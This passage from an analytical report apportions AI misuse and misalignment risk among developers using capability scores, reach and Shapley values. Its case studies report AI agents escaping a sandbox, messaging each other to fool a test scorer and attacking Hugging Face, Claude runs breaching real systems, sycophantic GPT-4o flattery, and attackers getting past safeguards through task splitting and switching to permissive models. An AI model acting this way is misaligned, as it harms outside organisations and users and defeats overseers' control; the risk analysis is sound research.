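| Developer | Best-scoring model | ECI score (90% interval) | Share if d = 5 | Share if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 24% | 61% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 22% | 36% |
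| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 12% | 2% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 11% | 1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | 8% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 (152.2–156.1) | 8% | under 1% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 (152.1–156.6) | 8% | under 1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 (152.4–155.9) | 7% | under 1% |

*The shares are calculated from the unrounded scores and assume equal use of every developer's models.*

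The top of the table is out of date. Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November, the highest of any model at that point. That score is not comparable with those in the table, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which changes old scores. GPT-4, for example, scores 126 in the data behind the table but 122 in Globaia's November version. Meta's position is also out of date. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, describes Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October, as the company's first frontier model.

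Small errors in the scores matter much more when d is small. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the table is 0.8 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. If OpenAI's score were two points higher, Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined risk would fall from 53 to 46 percent with d = 5, but from 63 to 30 percent with d = 1. The choice of index also affects the shares. Version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's own index gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same score of 53, which would give the two companies equal shares whatever the value of d.

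The conversion may also assign too much of the risk to makers of open-weight models. Developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the scores understate the gap between those models and closed ones.

Time horizon is a reasonable starting point for choosing d. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so an analyst who thinks that a model that can do tasks twice as long is twice as hazardous should use d = 5. The correspondence still looks about right. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At 5 points per doubling, that means the time horizon doubles every 130 days, and Globaia's estimate is 129 days.

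The same trend makes very small values of d hard to believe for everyday harms. The hazard of the best available model rises about sevenfold in a year if d = 5, but by a factor of about 16,000 if d = 1. A conversation with this year's best model surely doesn't carry 16,000 times the expected fraud of a conversation with last year's. Such a steep rise is possible for an attack that last year's models could not help with at all, though probably only over the few points in which models acquire the missing skill. For some other harms, better models may make fewer dangerous mistakes, in which case hazard falls as the score rises and no positive d is right.

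The choice of d also determines whether capability can make up for a large difference in reach. In the Harbour and Summit example, Summit's model needed 12,500 times the hazard of Harbour's for the two developers to have equal shares. That would take a lead of about 14 points if d = 1, but 68 points if d = 5, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and the best model of November 2026.

For a common harm, researchers could estimate d by comparing confirmed incidents per million hours of use across models with different scores, if they could adjust for differences in safeguards and in who uses each model. Developers have most of the usage data needed. Researchers have no rate to compare for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they should publish the shares for several values of d.

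A threshold rule, under which only models above a danger level L count and all of them count equally, is a limiting case of the same idea. It assumes that hazard jumps at L, where the formula above has it doubling steadily. A curve that levels off connects the two:

weight = 1 / (1 + 2^((L − score) / d))

This weight still doubles every d points far below L, but it levels off at 1 far above L. As d shrinks towards zero, the curve turns into a step.

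With L at 164, the developers that score 167 and 165 each get half of the risk, and the one at 160 gets none. With L at 166, the leader gets all of it, and with L at 158, each gets a third. The rule makes sense for a harm that requires some definite ability, but the result depends entirely on where L is. The rule also gives an odd result when another model passes L. If L is 164 and the third developer's next model passes it, the other two developers' shares drop from a half to a third, although their own models are as dangerous as before and total risk has gone up.

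### Released models and held models

Most public scores are for models that anyone can buy, but a developer's best model may be a *withheld model*, one that it runs but offers only to selected organisations or not at all.

Two AI products sometimes differ only in their safeguards. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, on all its paid plans. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

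Safeguards also make a released model's score a less exact measure of its capability. When they flagged a prompt to the earlier Fable 5, an evaluator using Anthropic's API got a refusal and could either count the task as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index, so the resulting score reflects the performance of two models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also gives results for the newer model with safeguards on, unless it notes otherwise.

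These choices affect comparisons between companies. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

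Which version to score depends on who could do harm with it. An ordinary customer who plans an attack has the released model, so the score for that risk should be the one with safeguards on. An approved customer who abuses special access has the withheld version, as does a thief who copies the weights from the developer's computers. The withheld version is also the one to score for the risk that a model misbehaves inside the company, as Anthropic has reported of its own models in testing and internal use.

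Outsiders learn late about models withheld from public release because the developer decides who may test them and what the testers may publish. Nobody could independently evaluate Mythos 5 after its launch, since Anthropic had not released it publicly. Epoch requires results on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a general score, and Mythos 5 does not appear in the data behind the table. A developer's own scores can't replace independent ones. For example, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI relies on hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to a page of research notes titled *Epoch AI*.

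Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models. Globaia recounts that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since, on Anthropic's version of the index. The report came out on 5 November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Patience reports that Anthropic has also begun to embed outside evaluators. This could shorten the delay if they are free to publish what they find.

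At 29 points a year, a model that Anthropic finishes three months before release would be about 7 points better than a model it is releasing now. With d = 5, this would multiply Anthropic's weight by 2.7. At the public trend of 14 points a year, the same three months would be worth 3.5 points and multiply the weight by 1.6. (Points on the two indexes may not be the same size, so the first of these figures is rougher.)

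A hidden lead changes the shares only if it differs between developers. If every developer held a model four points better than its best released one, all the gaps would stay the same, and so would the shares. Public scores mainly understate the share of risk for a developer that holds its models back much longer than its rivals do.

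## Choosing a basis for misuse risk

The right basis for misuse risk depends mostly on how wrongdoers choose a model. Some use whichever one is at hand, such as the assistant already on their phone, and the risk from them follows deployment reach. Others look for the model that serves them best, and will pay for it or steal access to it. The risk from this second group follows capability, so the size of a model's ordinary user base is a poor guide to its share of that risk.

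### Three models and two kinds of attacker

Suppose model A has 10 million users and gives an attacker a 3 percent chance of success. Model B has 60 million users and gives a 2 percent chance, and model C has 30 million and gives 1 percent. One user in 100,000 is an attacker, so A has 100 attackers, B has 600 and C has 300. Each attacker tries once, and every successful attack does the same amount of harm.

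If attackers use the model they already have, A's attackers succeed 3 times on average (100 × 3 percent), B's 12 times and C's 3 times. Their shares of the 18 successes are 17, 67 and 17 percent. Dividing the risk by users alone would give 10, 60 and 30 percent, which overstates C's share because C's model helps attackers least.

Now suppose that every attacker can switch to the best model. All 1,000 use A, and 30 succeed. Without A, they would use B and 20 would still succeed, so assigning all of the harm to A would be too simple. The Shapley value accounts for this substitution by averaging what each model adds over every order in which the models could be introduced.

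| Order of arrival | Successes A adds | Successes B adds | Successes C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 18.3 | 8.3 | 3.3 |

The shares are 61 percent for A, 28 percent for B and 11 percent for C. A quicker way to get the same result is to split each success equally among the models that could provide it. All three could provide ten of the successes, only A and B could provide another ten, and only A could provide the last ten.

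Removing B alone would still leave 30 successes, because all the attackers use A anyway. Removing A alone would reduce them to 20, and removing both would reduce them to 10. B's 28 percent reflects how much B matters as a substitute, so it doesn't predict what a ban on B would achieve. It may be a reasonable basis for a levy, but it is the wrong figure for a regulator deciding whether to take B off the market.

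Both sets of shares follow from the same rule, applied under different assumptions about the attackers. If attackers who lose their model give up instead of switching to another, each model adds its own successes whatever order the models arrive in, so the Shapley values are again 3, 12 and 3.

Real attackers include both those who switch models and those who don't. If half of each model's attackers switch to A and the rest stay with their current model, A and B have almost equal shares of the misuse risk.

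| Model | Users | Chance of success | Share if nobody switches | Share if half switch | Share if everyone switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 3% | 17% | 44% | 61% |
| B | 60 million | 2% | 67% | 42% | 28% |
| C | 30 million | 1% | 17% | 13% | 11% |

*Invented figures. Some columns do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.*

A overtakes B once about 47 percent of attackers switch. With numbers like these, an analyst would only need to know whether the proportion is well above or well below half.

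The calculation for attackers who switch ignores user numbers. If all three models gave a 2 percent chance of success, it would assign each a third of the risk, even though B has six times as many users as A. But attackers gain nothing by moving between equally good models, so most would presumably stay where they are, and the risk would again depend on user numbers. Capability is the right basis only if attackers have a reason to switch as well as the ability.

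### Grok on X

An AI model needs only ordinary capability to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and other tools could already do so when Grok, xAI's chatbot, began producing them in huge numbers. In late December 2025, users of the social network X started asking Grok to sexualise photos of women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly from its own account. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, and conservatively estimate that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online hate and disinformation, put the number of sexualised images at just over 3 million.

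The two estimates differ partly because the Times counted only images of women, while the Center also counted images of men and children and began its period two days earlier. Times reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to classify images as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's calculation. The Center found 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000 and applied that proportion to the total of 4.6 million images.

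The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 on X. With so few images, chance alone could move that estimate by about a fifth in either direction. The Center also counted people in swimwear as sexualised, so a stricter definition would give a lower total, but only a much stricter one would change the conclusion. One of the largest forums for fake sexual material hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, although one video is not equivalent to one image.

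A better model doesn't seem to explain the surge. Grok had posted only 311,762 images in the previous nine days, about a fourteenth as many. Conger and colleagues say interest exploded on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. On 8 January X limited image generation to users who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell significantly. This pattern fits people using whatever tool is easy to reach. But some users may have moved elsewhere, which the public count wouldn't show. Grok's own app and website kept making sexual content in private.

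The case supports reach as a basis, but the usual measures of reach would have understated xAI's share of the harm, and capability would have been little better. Grok has a small share of assistant users and xAI ranks low on Epoch's general index, so either measure would assign xAI less than a tenth of this harm, even though xAI's model produced the images and they appeared on a platform xAI owns.

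The analyst needs to know, more narrowly, how many people can request such an image where they already spend their time, and how often the model produces one. Imran Ahmed, the Center's chief executive, similarly says that earlier tools for "nudifying" photos never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

### Attackers who choose their tools

Spies and professional criminals have more reason to compare models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while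 people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. (Because people gave the orders, this was misuse; an agent that attacked without instruction would be a matter of misalignment.)

While helping the group, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, and its own software mainly connected those tools to Claude.

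This campaign adds almost nothing to a count of users, because such a count gives a team of state-sponsored spies the same weight as a few ordinary users. The case is also weak evidence that skilled attackers choose capable tools over popular ones. It fits that idea, since Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT, but Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude. The group may have used other models as well, and a group that preferred ChatGPT or Gemini would not appear in Anthropic's records.

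Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian-speaking criminal, clearly looking for the best model available, tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. All the attempts failed, including attacks on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

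The same attacker was less selective about models in other work. After stealing a victim's API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model, they switched to using those keys for their attacks. Several other groups did the same, and one activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A stolen key lets an attacker use a model for free and makes the activity look like the legitimate customer's. A model with many business customers also has more keys to steal. Reach can therefore increase misuse even among attackers who care about quality, because it affects which models they can get.

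Some attackers can switch between models with almost no effort. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes attack software that Google's threat researchers discovered on an exposed server. Its operator had connected it to several frontier models and to others that ran locally. Underground shops also resell stolen access to models, and some victims have faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. The assumption that attackers can switch to the best model is nearly true for an operator with this kind of set-up. It fails if the software needs several models to work together, because removing any of them could then stop the attack.

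Technical skill seems to be a poor guide to which attackers benefit greatly from a good model. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Each score combined the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The correlation between technical skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8 percent of the variation.

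Guru and colleagues also found that the proportion of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. Low- and mid-skilled people increasingly used Claude for live operations as well as preparation. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and they studied only accounts with enough detail to analyse. The scores also measure how much an account should concern defenders, not how much harm it did. An analyst shouldn't put them straight into a risk calculation, but they are a good reason not to limit the capability basis to expert attackers.

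### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic was in roughly the position of Summit, the invented developer with the strongest model and forty customers. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic decided not to release it generally. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

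This is an example of *differential access*, a strategy that gives defenders an advantage by controlling who can use a powerful capability. A developer might offer modest capabilities to everyone, vet customers who want stronger ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a few trusted organisations. Withholding a model from everybody would leave defenders unprepared when attackers steal it, build their own or use an open model that is only slightly behind. But restricting access to very few users leaves out many organisations that need protection, and vetting more of them takes a lot of work.

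Anthropic has gradually widened access to its advanced cyber capabilities. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, reports that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and announces the addition of about 150 organisations. In October the company introduced three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply. It also limited Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations at first, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

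Despite the restrictions, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's practices. They reportedly kept using it, but not for cyberattacks. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also concluded that China already had the model, but his only evidence was the ease of this breach.

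Even so, the restriction probably prevented some misuse. In its September report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable models but plenty on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, as one would expect if limited access and safeguards were working. However, the report is the developer's own account and covers only what it detected, so it would not include a thief running a copied model on other computers.

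The restriction could not stop attackers from using something else. According to Help Net Security, Google counted 22 exploits of previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes October's wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise.

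Disclosures are an ambiguous sign because defenders also disclose the flaws they find, and the Glasswing partners found thousands. A successful defensive programme would therefore increase disclosures, and it may also help some attackers. The software that Google discovered compares a program's code before and after a patch, identifies the flaw that the patch fixed, and attacks systems without the patch. An attacker with a weaker model could use this method to exploit a flaw that a defender found with Mythos.

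Restricting one of the three invented models changes the shares of all three. Suppose A's developer restricts it, and only 100 of the 1,000 attackers can still get it, through theft or abuse of approved access. The other 900 use B. Successes fall from 30 to 21, and the shares become 9 percent for A, 68 percent for B and 23 percent for C. C's share has more than doubled, although C is no more dangerous than before, because most attackers now have only C to fall back on if they lose B.

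The benefit lasts only while no other model matches A. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If B improved until it also gave attackers a 3 percent chance of success, they would again succeed 30 times, however carefully A's developer guarded it.

### Safeguards and what an attacker can obtain

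Access limits restrict who can use a model, and safeguards restrict what those people can get it to do. In both cases, the relevant capability is what an attacker can obtain, which may be far below what the model shows on benchmarks.

Suppose A is open to everyone again, but its safeguards cut an attacker's chance of success from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, while B and C have no safeguards. Attackers who can switch now choose B, and 20 of the 1,000 succeed. The Shapley value gives A 8 percent of the risk, B 71 percent and C 21 percent. A still has the highest score but now has the smallest share. Its safeguards cut its usefulness to attackers by five-sixths but reduced total harm by only a third, because the attackers moved to B.

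Anthropic's September report describes people reacting to safeguards in much this way. One platform gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Its developers got around Claude's safeguards by building a feature that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. In another case, the safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models confined a virus researcher to two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, but their choices show that they wanted strong models and settled for ones that would answer their requests.

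A refusal may transfer a risk to another developer instead of removing it. In that case, the total risk falls only by the difference in how much help the two models would give. An analyst who looks only at the refusing developer's records would count the whole risk as removed.

Some harmful work also gets past safeguards. The espionage group persuaded Claude to help by posing as employees of a legitimate security company and breaking the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own. In a biology case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. Its safeguards didn't block the work, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic concludes that automated filters can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical research, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes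 for trusted users.

The discount for safeguards should depend on the attacker as well as the model. A filter that stops nearly every novice may only slow down a state-sponsored team with time to experiment. The same model could reasonably be assigned a small share of the risk from novices and a much larger share of the risk from state-sponsored teams. Developers test their safeguards, but an analyst would need to know how often each type of attacker succeeds, measured the same way for every developer.

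Open-weight models generally deserve little or no discount, because the developer can't block requests or ban accounts, and users can retrain the model to refuse less. One of the weapons researchers in Anthropic's report already ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. If an open-weight model is good enough for a particular attack, it may deserve a larger share of the risk than a stronger model that usually refuses.

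### How much the models help

So far the chances of success have included attacks that would have worked without any AI. The quantity that matters is *uplift*, or how much more harm someone can do with a model than without one. Suppose attackers would succeed 0.9 percent of the time with ordinary tools alone. Model C, with its 1 percent chance, then adds only 0.1 percentage points. If nobody switches, the shares based on uplift are 23 percent for A, 73 percent for B and 3 percent for C. C's share was 17 percent in the original calculation.

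Randomised trials are the cleanest way to measure uplift, because they compare similar people with and without a model. Hong and colleagues ran one in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks, with or without help from mid-2025 models. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole series of tasks, but so few did in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also provides no direct evidence about trained biologists, who may know better what to ask, or about the stronger models of 2026.

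The evidence from cyberattacks is more worrying, but it lacks a comparison group. One activist in Anthropic's September report gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets while working alone with Claude. Anthropic believes that campaigns like this would previously have required a team. Nobody knows how many of those targets the same person would have broken into without a model, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable. It notes that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mainly benefited from having the model do work for them, which many models may be able to do. If so, the best model's lead over its rivals matters less for these attacks than one would expect from benchmark scores.

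Models' help with writing may do little for propaganda. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little observable engagement. The operations with the widest genuine reach had state broadcasters to distribute their material. An audience was harder to get than text, so neither a developer's number of users nor its best capability score is likely to predict this harm well.

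### How to choose

For each kind of misuse, the analyst should ask whether a typical wrongdoer would gain enough from a better model to seek it out. If not, each developer's share should be proportional to the amount its models are used for that purpose, multiplied by the uplift that remains after safeguards. If so, the analyst should apply the Shapley value to the uplift wrongdoers can obtain from each model. Where both kinds of attacker are common, the analyst can estimate how many would switch to a better model and combine the two calculations, as in the example where half of them switched.

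Under this rule, reach is the better basis for sexualised images and probably for everyday fraud. Obtainable capability is better for skilled break-ins and biological weapons, although there is only weak evidence that current models help much with biological weapons.

Reach is probably the wrong basis if serious incidents cluster at developers with few users, or if people refused by one model repeatedly turn to another. Capability is probably the wrong basis if most incidents involve weaker models even though the strongest is just as accessible. The lack of attacks with Mythos doesn't count as evidence against capability, because few attackers could get access to it. Capability is also a doubtful basis if harm rises and falls with publicity, price or the placement of a button while the models stay the same, as happened with Grok.

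The best test comes when a developer withdraws or restricts a model. If attackers were using whatever model they already had, most of the harm done with that model should disappear. If they were choosing the best model for the job, they would switch to the next best one they can get, and total harm should fall only by the difference in the harm they can do with each.

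## Choosing a basis for misalignment risk

Unlike misuse, misalignment can cause harm without anyone intending it, whether a customer or one of the developer's own researchers started the model. Deployment reach leaves out the copies that a developer runs for testing and research, which often include its strongest models. In 2026, copies of this kind broke into other companies' systems.

### Harm from models without customers

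In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, though no person had told them to, they began to exchange messages, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform.

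METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

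Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, accounted for about 5 percent of it. An analyst who measured reach model by model would have assigned the research model no risk, because it had no users, customers or revenue.

The attack doesn't show which basis is better for comparing developers, because OpenAI has the most users as well as one of the strongest models and would get a large share on either basis. But a developer with no customers could have caused the same harm in the same way, and apportioning risk by reach would have given that developer no share.

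Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials it used to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by late July had not noticed the intrusions.

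Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests. Shah and colleagues would probably class much of the harm as mistakes, since the models mostly treated real computers as part of the exercise. However, in all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model continued after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. All six runs count under the wider definition of misalignment risk, which doesn't depend on what the model knew.

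The strongest unreleased models have since caused conflict inside both companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. It reports that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies have also discussed deploying future frontier models only internally.

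OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The company also pointed to delays in training a recent model that had given it time to improve security.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and staff worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. Still, neither reply disputes that the unreleased models are much stronger than the released ones. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, provides some separate evidence for OpenAI, publishing internal figures on how well the company's models predict text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The figures cover only the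 first stage of training and vary with a company's data and methods, so they are a poor way to compare OpenAI's unreleased models with Anthropic's.

If the companies kept their best models for themselves, apportioning risk by customers would mean treating those models as harmless, an assumption Anthropic's spokesperson rejected.

### Mild faults in widely used models

Reach matters for misalignment partly because rare faults usually appear only over many sessions. A fault that occurs in one session out of a million will probably not show up in a test of a thousand sessions, but it will appear about ten times a day in a service with ten million daily sessions. Customers also use models for tasks that the developer never tried, and some give the models access to email, files or payments.

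A fault can be mild in each conversation and still do a lot of harm in total. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people excessively. It praised bad ideas and encouraged some users' anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time. Suppose the flattery had led one in 100,000 of them into a seriously harmful decision. That would have been 5,000 people. (The rate is invented, since nobody measured the real one.)

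OpenAI had released o3, a more capable model than GPT-4o, earlier that month. A model doesn't need advanced skills to agree with someone. The harm depended mainly on how many people were talking to GPT-4o and how they reacted, so reach would have been a much better basis than capability.

OpenAI later blamed the flattery partly on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and acknowledged that it had not specifically tested for this fault before release. In *Introducing GPT-5*, published that August, OpenAI assessed its own product and claimed significant advances in minimising *sycophancy*, the usual name for the fault.

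The Hugging Face attack had a related cause. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating in a model that was learning to earn rewards for completing tasks. In both cases, training rewarded something other than what the developer wanted. But the Hugging Face fault was severe and involved about a thousand agents, while the other was mild and reached hundreds of millions of people, so knowing that a fault came from training is not enough to choose a basis.

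### Counting copies and permissions

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different parts of the same calculation:

expected harm = hazard per copy × number of running copies × permissions

*Permissions* are what a copy can read, change or run, measured against a standard such as one internal coding agent. A developer's *exposure* is the number of copies multiplied by their permissions. Capability affects the hazard per copy. Deployment reach is a rough guide to part of the exposure, but it omits internal deployment and counts a chat about recipes the same as an agent that can edit a company's accounts.

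Suppose that Summit, the invented developer with the strongest model, has 30,000 agents working on its own research and code, and that Harbour, which has a billion users, has 10 million public sessions running at any moment. These numbers are fairly realistic. A company with Anthropic's 5,300 employees would reach 30,000 agents if each employee ran about six. Sensor Tower's estimates of the time people spend on ChatGPT imply five to six million sessions at once.

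Excluding Summit's forty customers and any agents that Harbour runs internally, Harbour has 333 times as many running copies as Summit. The two developers have equal risk if a public session, given its more limited permissions, is 1/333 (0.3 percent) as hazardous as an internal agent.

| Hazard of a public session compared with an internal agent | Summit's share | Harbour's share |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.3% | 99.7% |
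| 3% | 9% | 91% |
| 1% | 23% | 77% |
| 0.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.03% | 91% | 9% |
| Nil | 100% | 0% |

*Invented figures. The hazard in the first column includes the difference in permissions.*

OpenAI's investigation produced a figure to compare with this break-even point. After the attack, the company built a test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it while attempting ExploitGym. This tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. If the factor were exactly 100, a public session would be 1 percent as hazardous as an internal agent, and Harbour would still have 77 percent of the risk.

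But OpenAI's comparison gave the model hacking exercises in both settings, and few people ask a chatbot to do one. Most chat sessions also can't run programs on anyone else's network. If these differences reduced the hazard by a further factor of 3.3, the two developers would carry equal risk, and the real reduction is probably much larger. Summit's agents therefore probably account for more of the risk of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face than Harbour's chats do. Harbour still has nearly all of the risk of harmful flattery, because agents that fix code all day interact with few people.

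The balance changes again if Harbour starts selling agents. Suppose 100,000 of its 10 million sessions are run by agents with the same permissions inside customers' companies as Summit's agents have inside Summit. The break-even point for these agents is 30 percent, a hundred times higher than for the sessions as a whole. If hazard doubles with every five points on Epoch's capability index, Summit's model would need a lead of almost nine points for its agents to pose the same risk as Harbour's, which is about the gap between the first and last of the eight developers in Epoch's August scores. An analyst should therefore separate agents from chats before separating internal use from public use.

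Testing also adds to exposure. Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At that scale, even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce tens of thousands of incidents. For example, a fault in 1.5 percent of a million runs would appear 15,000 times, even with no customers using the model.

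Multiplying by the number of copies also assumes that each copy fails separately. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, so the harm they did together was probably greater than 1,200 isolated agents could have done. A group of 1,200 contains about 720,000 possible pairs, and doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If harm grows with the number of agents that can cooperate, a developer with one large connected group should get more than a proportional share. Public sessions would add less on this view because they normally can't contact one another. (OpenAI's agents were not supposed to be able to either.)

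### How capability affects hazard

If a harm requires a skill that Summit's model has and Harbour's lacks, the hazard of Harbour's model is zero, so Summit has all the risk, however many sessions Harbour runs.

This is still nearly true if the hazard is slightly above zero. With ten million sessions, Harbour's share stays below 1 percent as long as each session is less than about 0.003 percent as hazardous as one of Summit's agents.

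If Harbour's next model acquires the skill and Harbour gives it to everyone, Harbour's share of the risk would jump from nothing to 77 percent, assuming its sessions carry 1 percent of the hazard of Summit's agents. Total risk would more than quadruple. Harbour's reach makes no difference to this risk until its model passes the threshold, and then it accounts for most of the risk. Analysts should therefore track exposure even for developers whose models seem too weak to matter, especially since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' capabilities soon.

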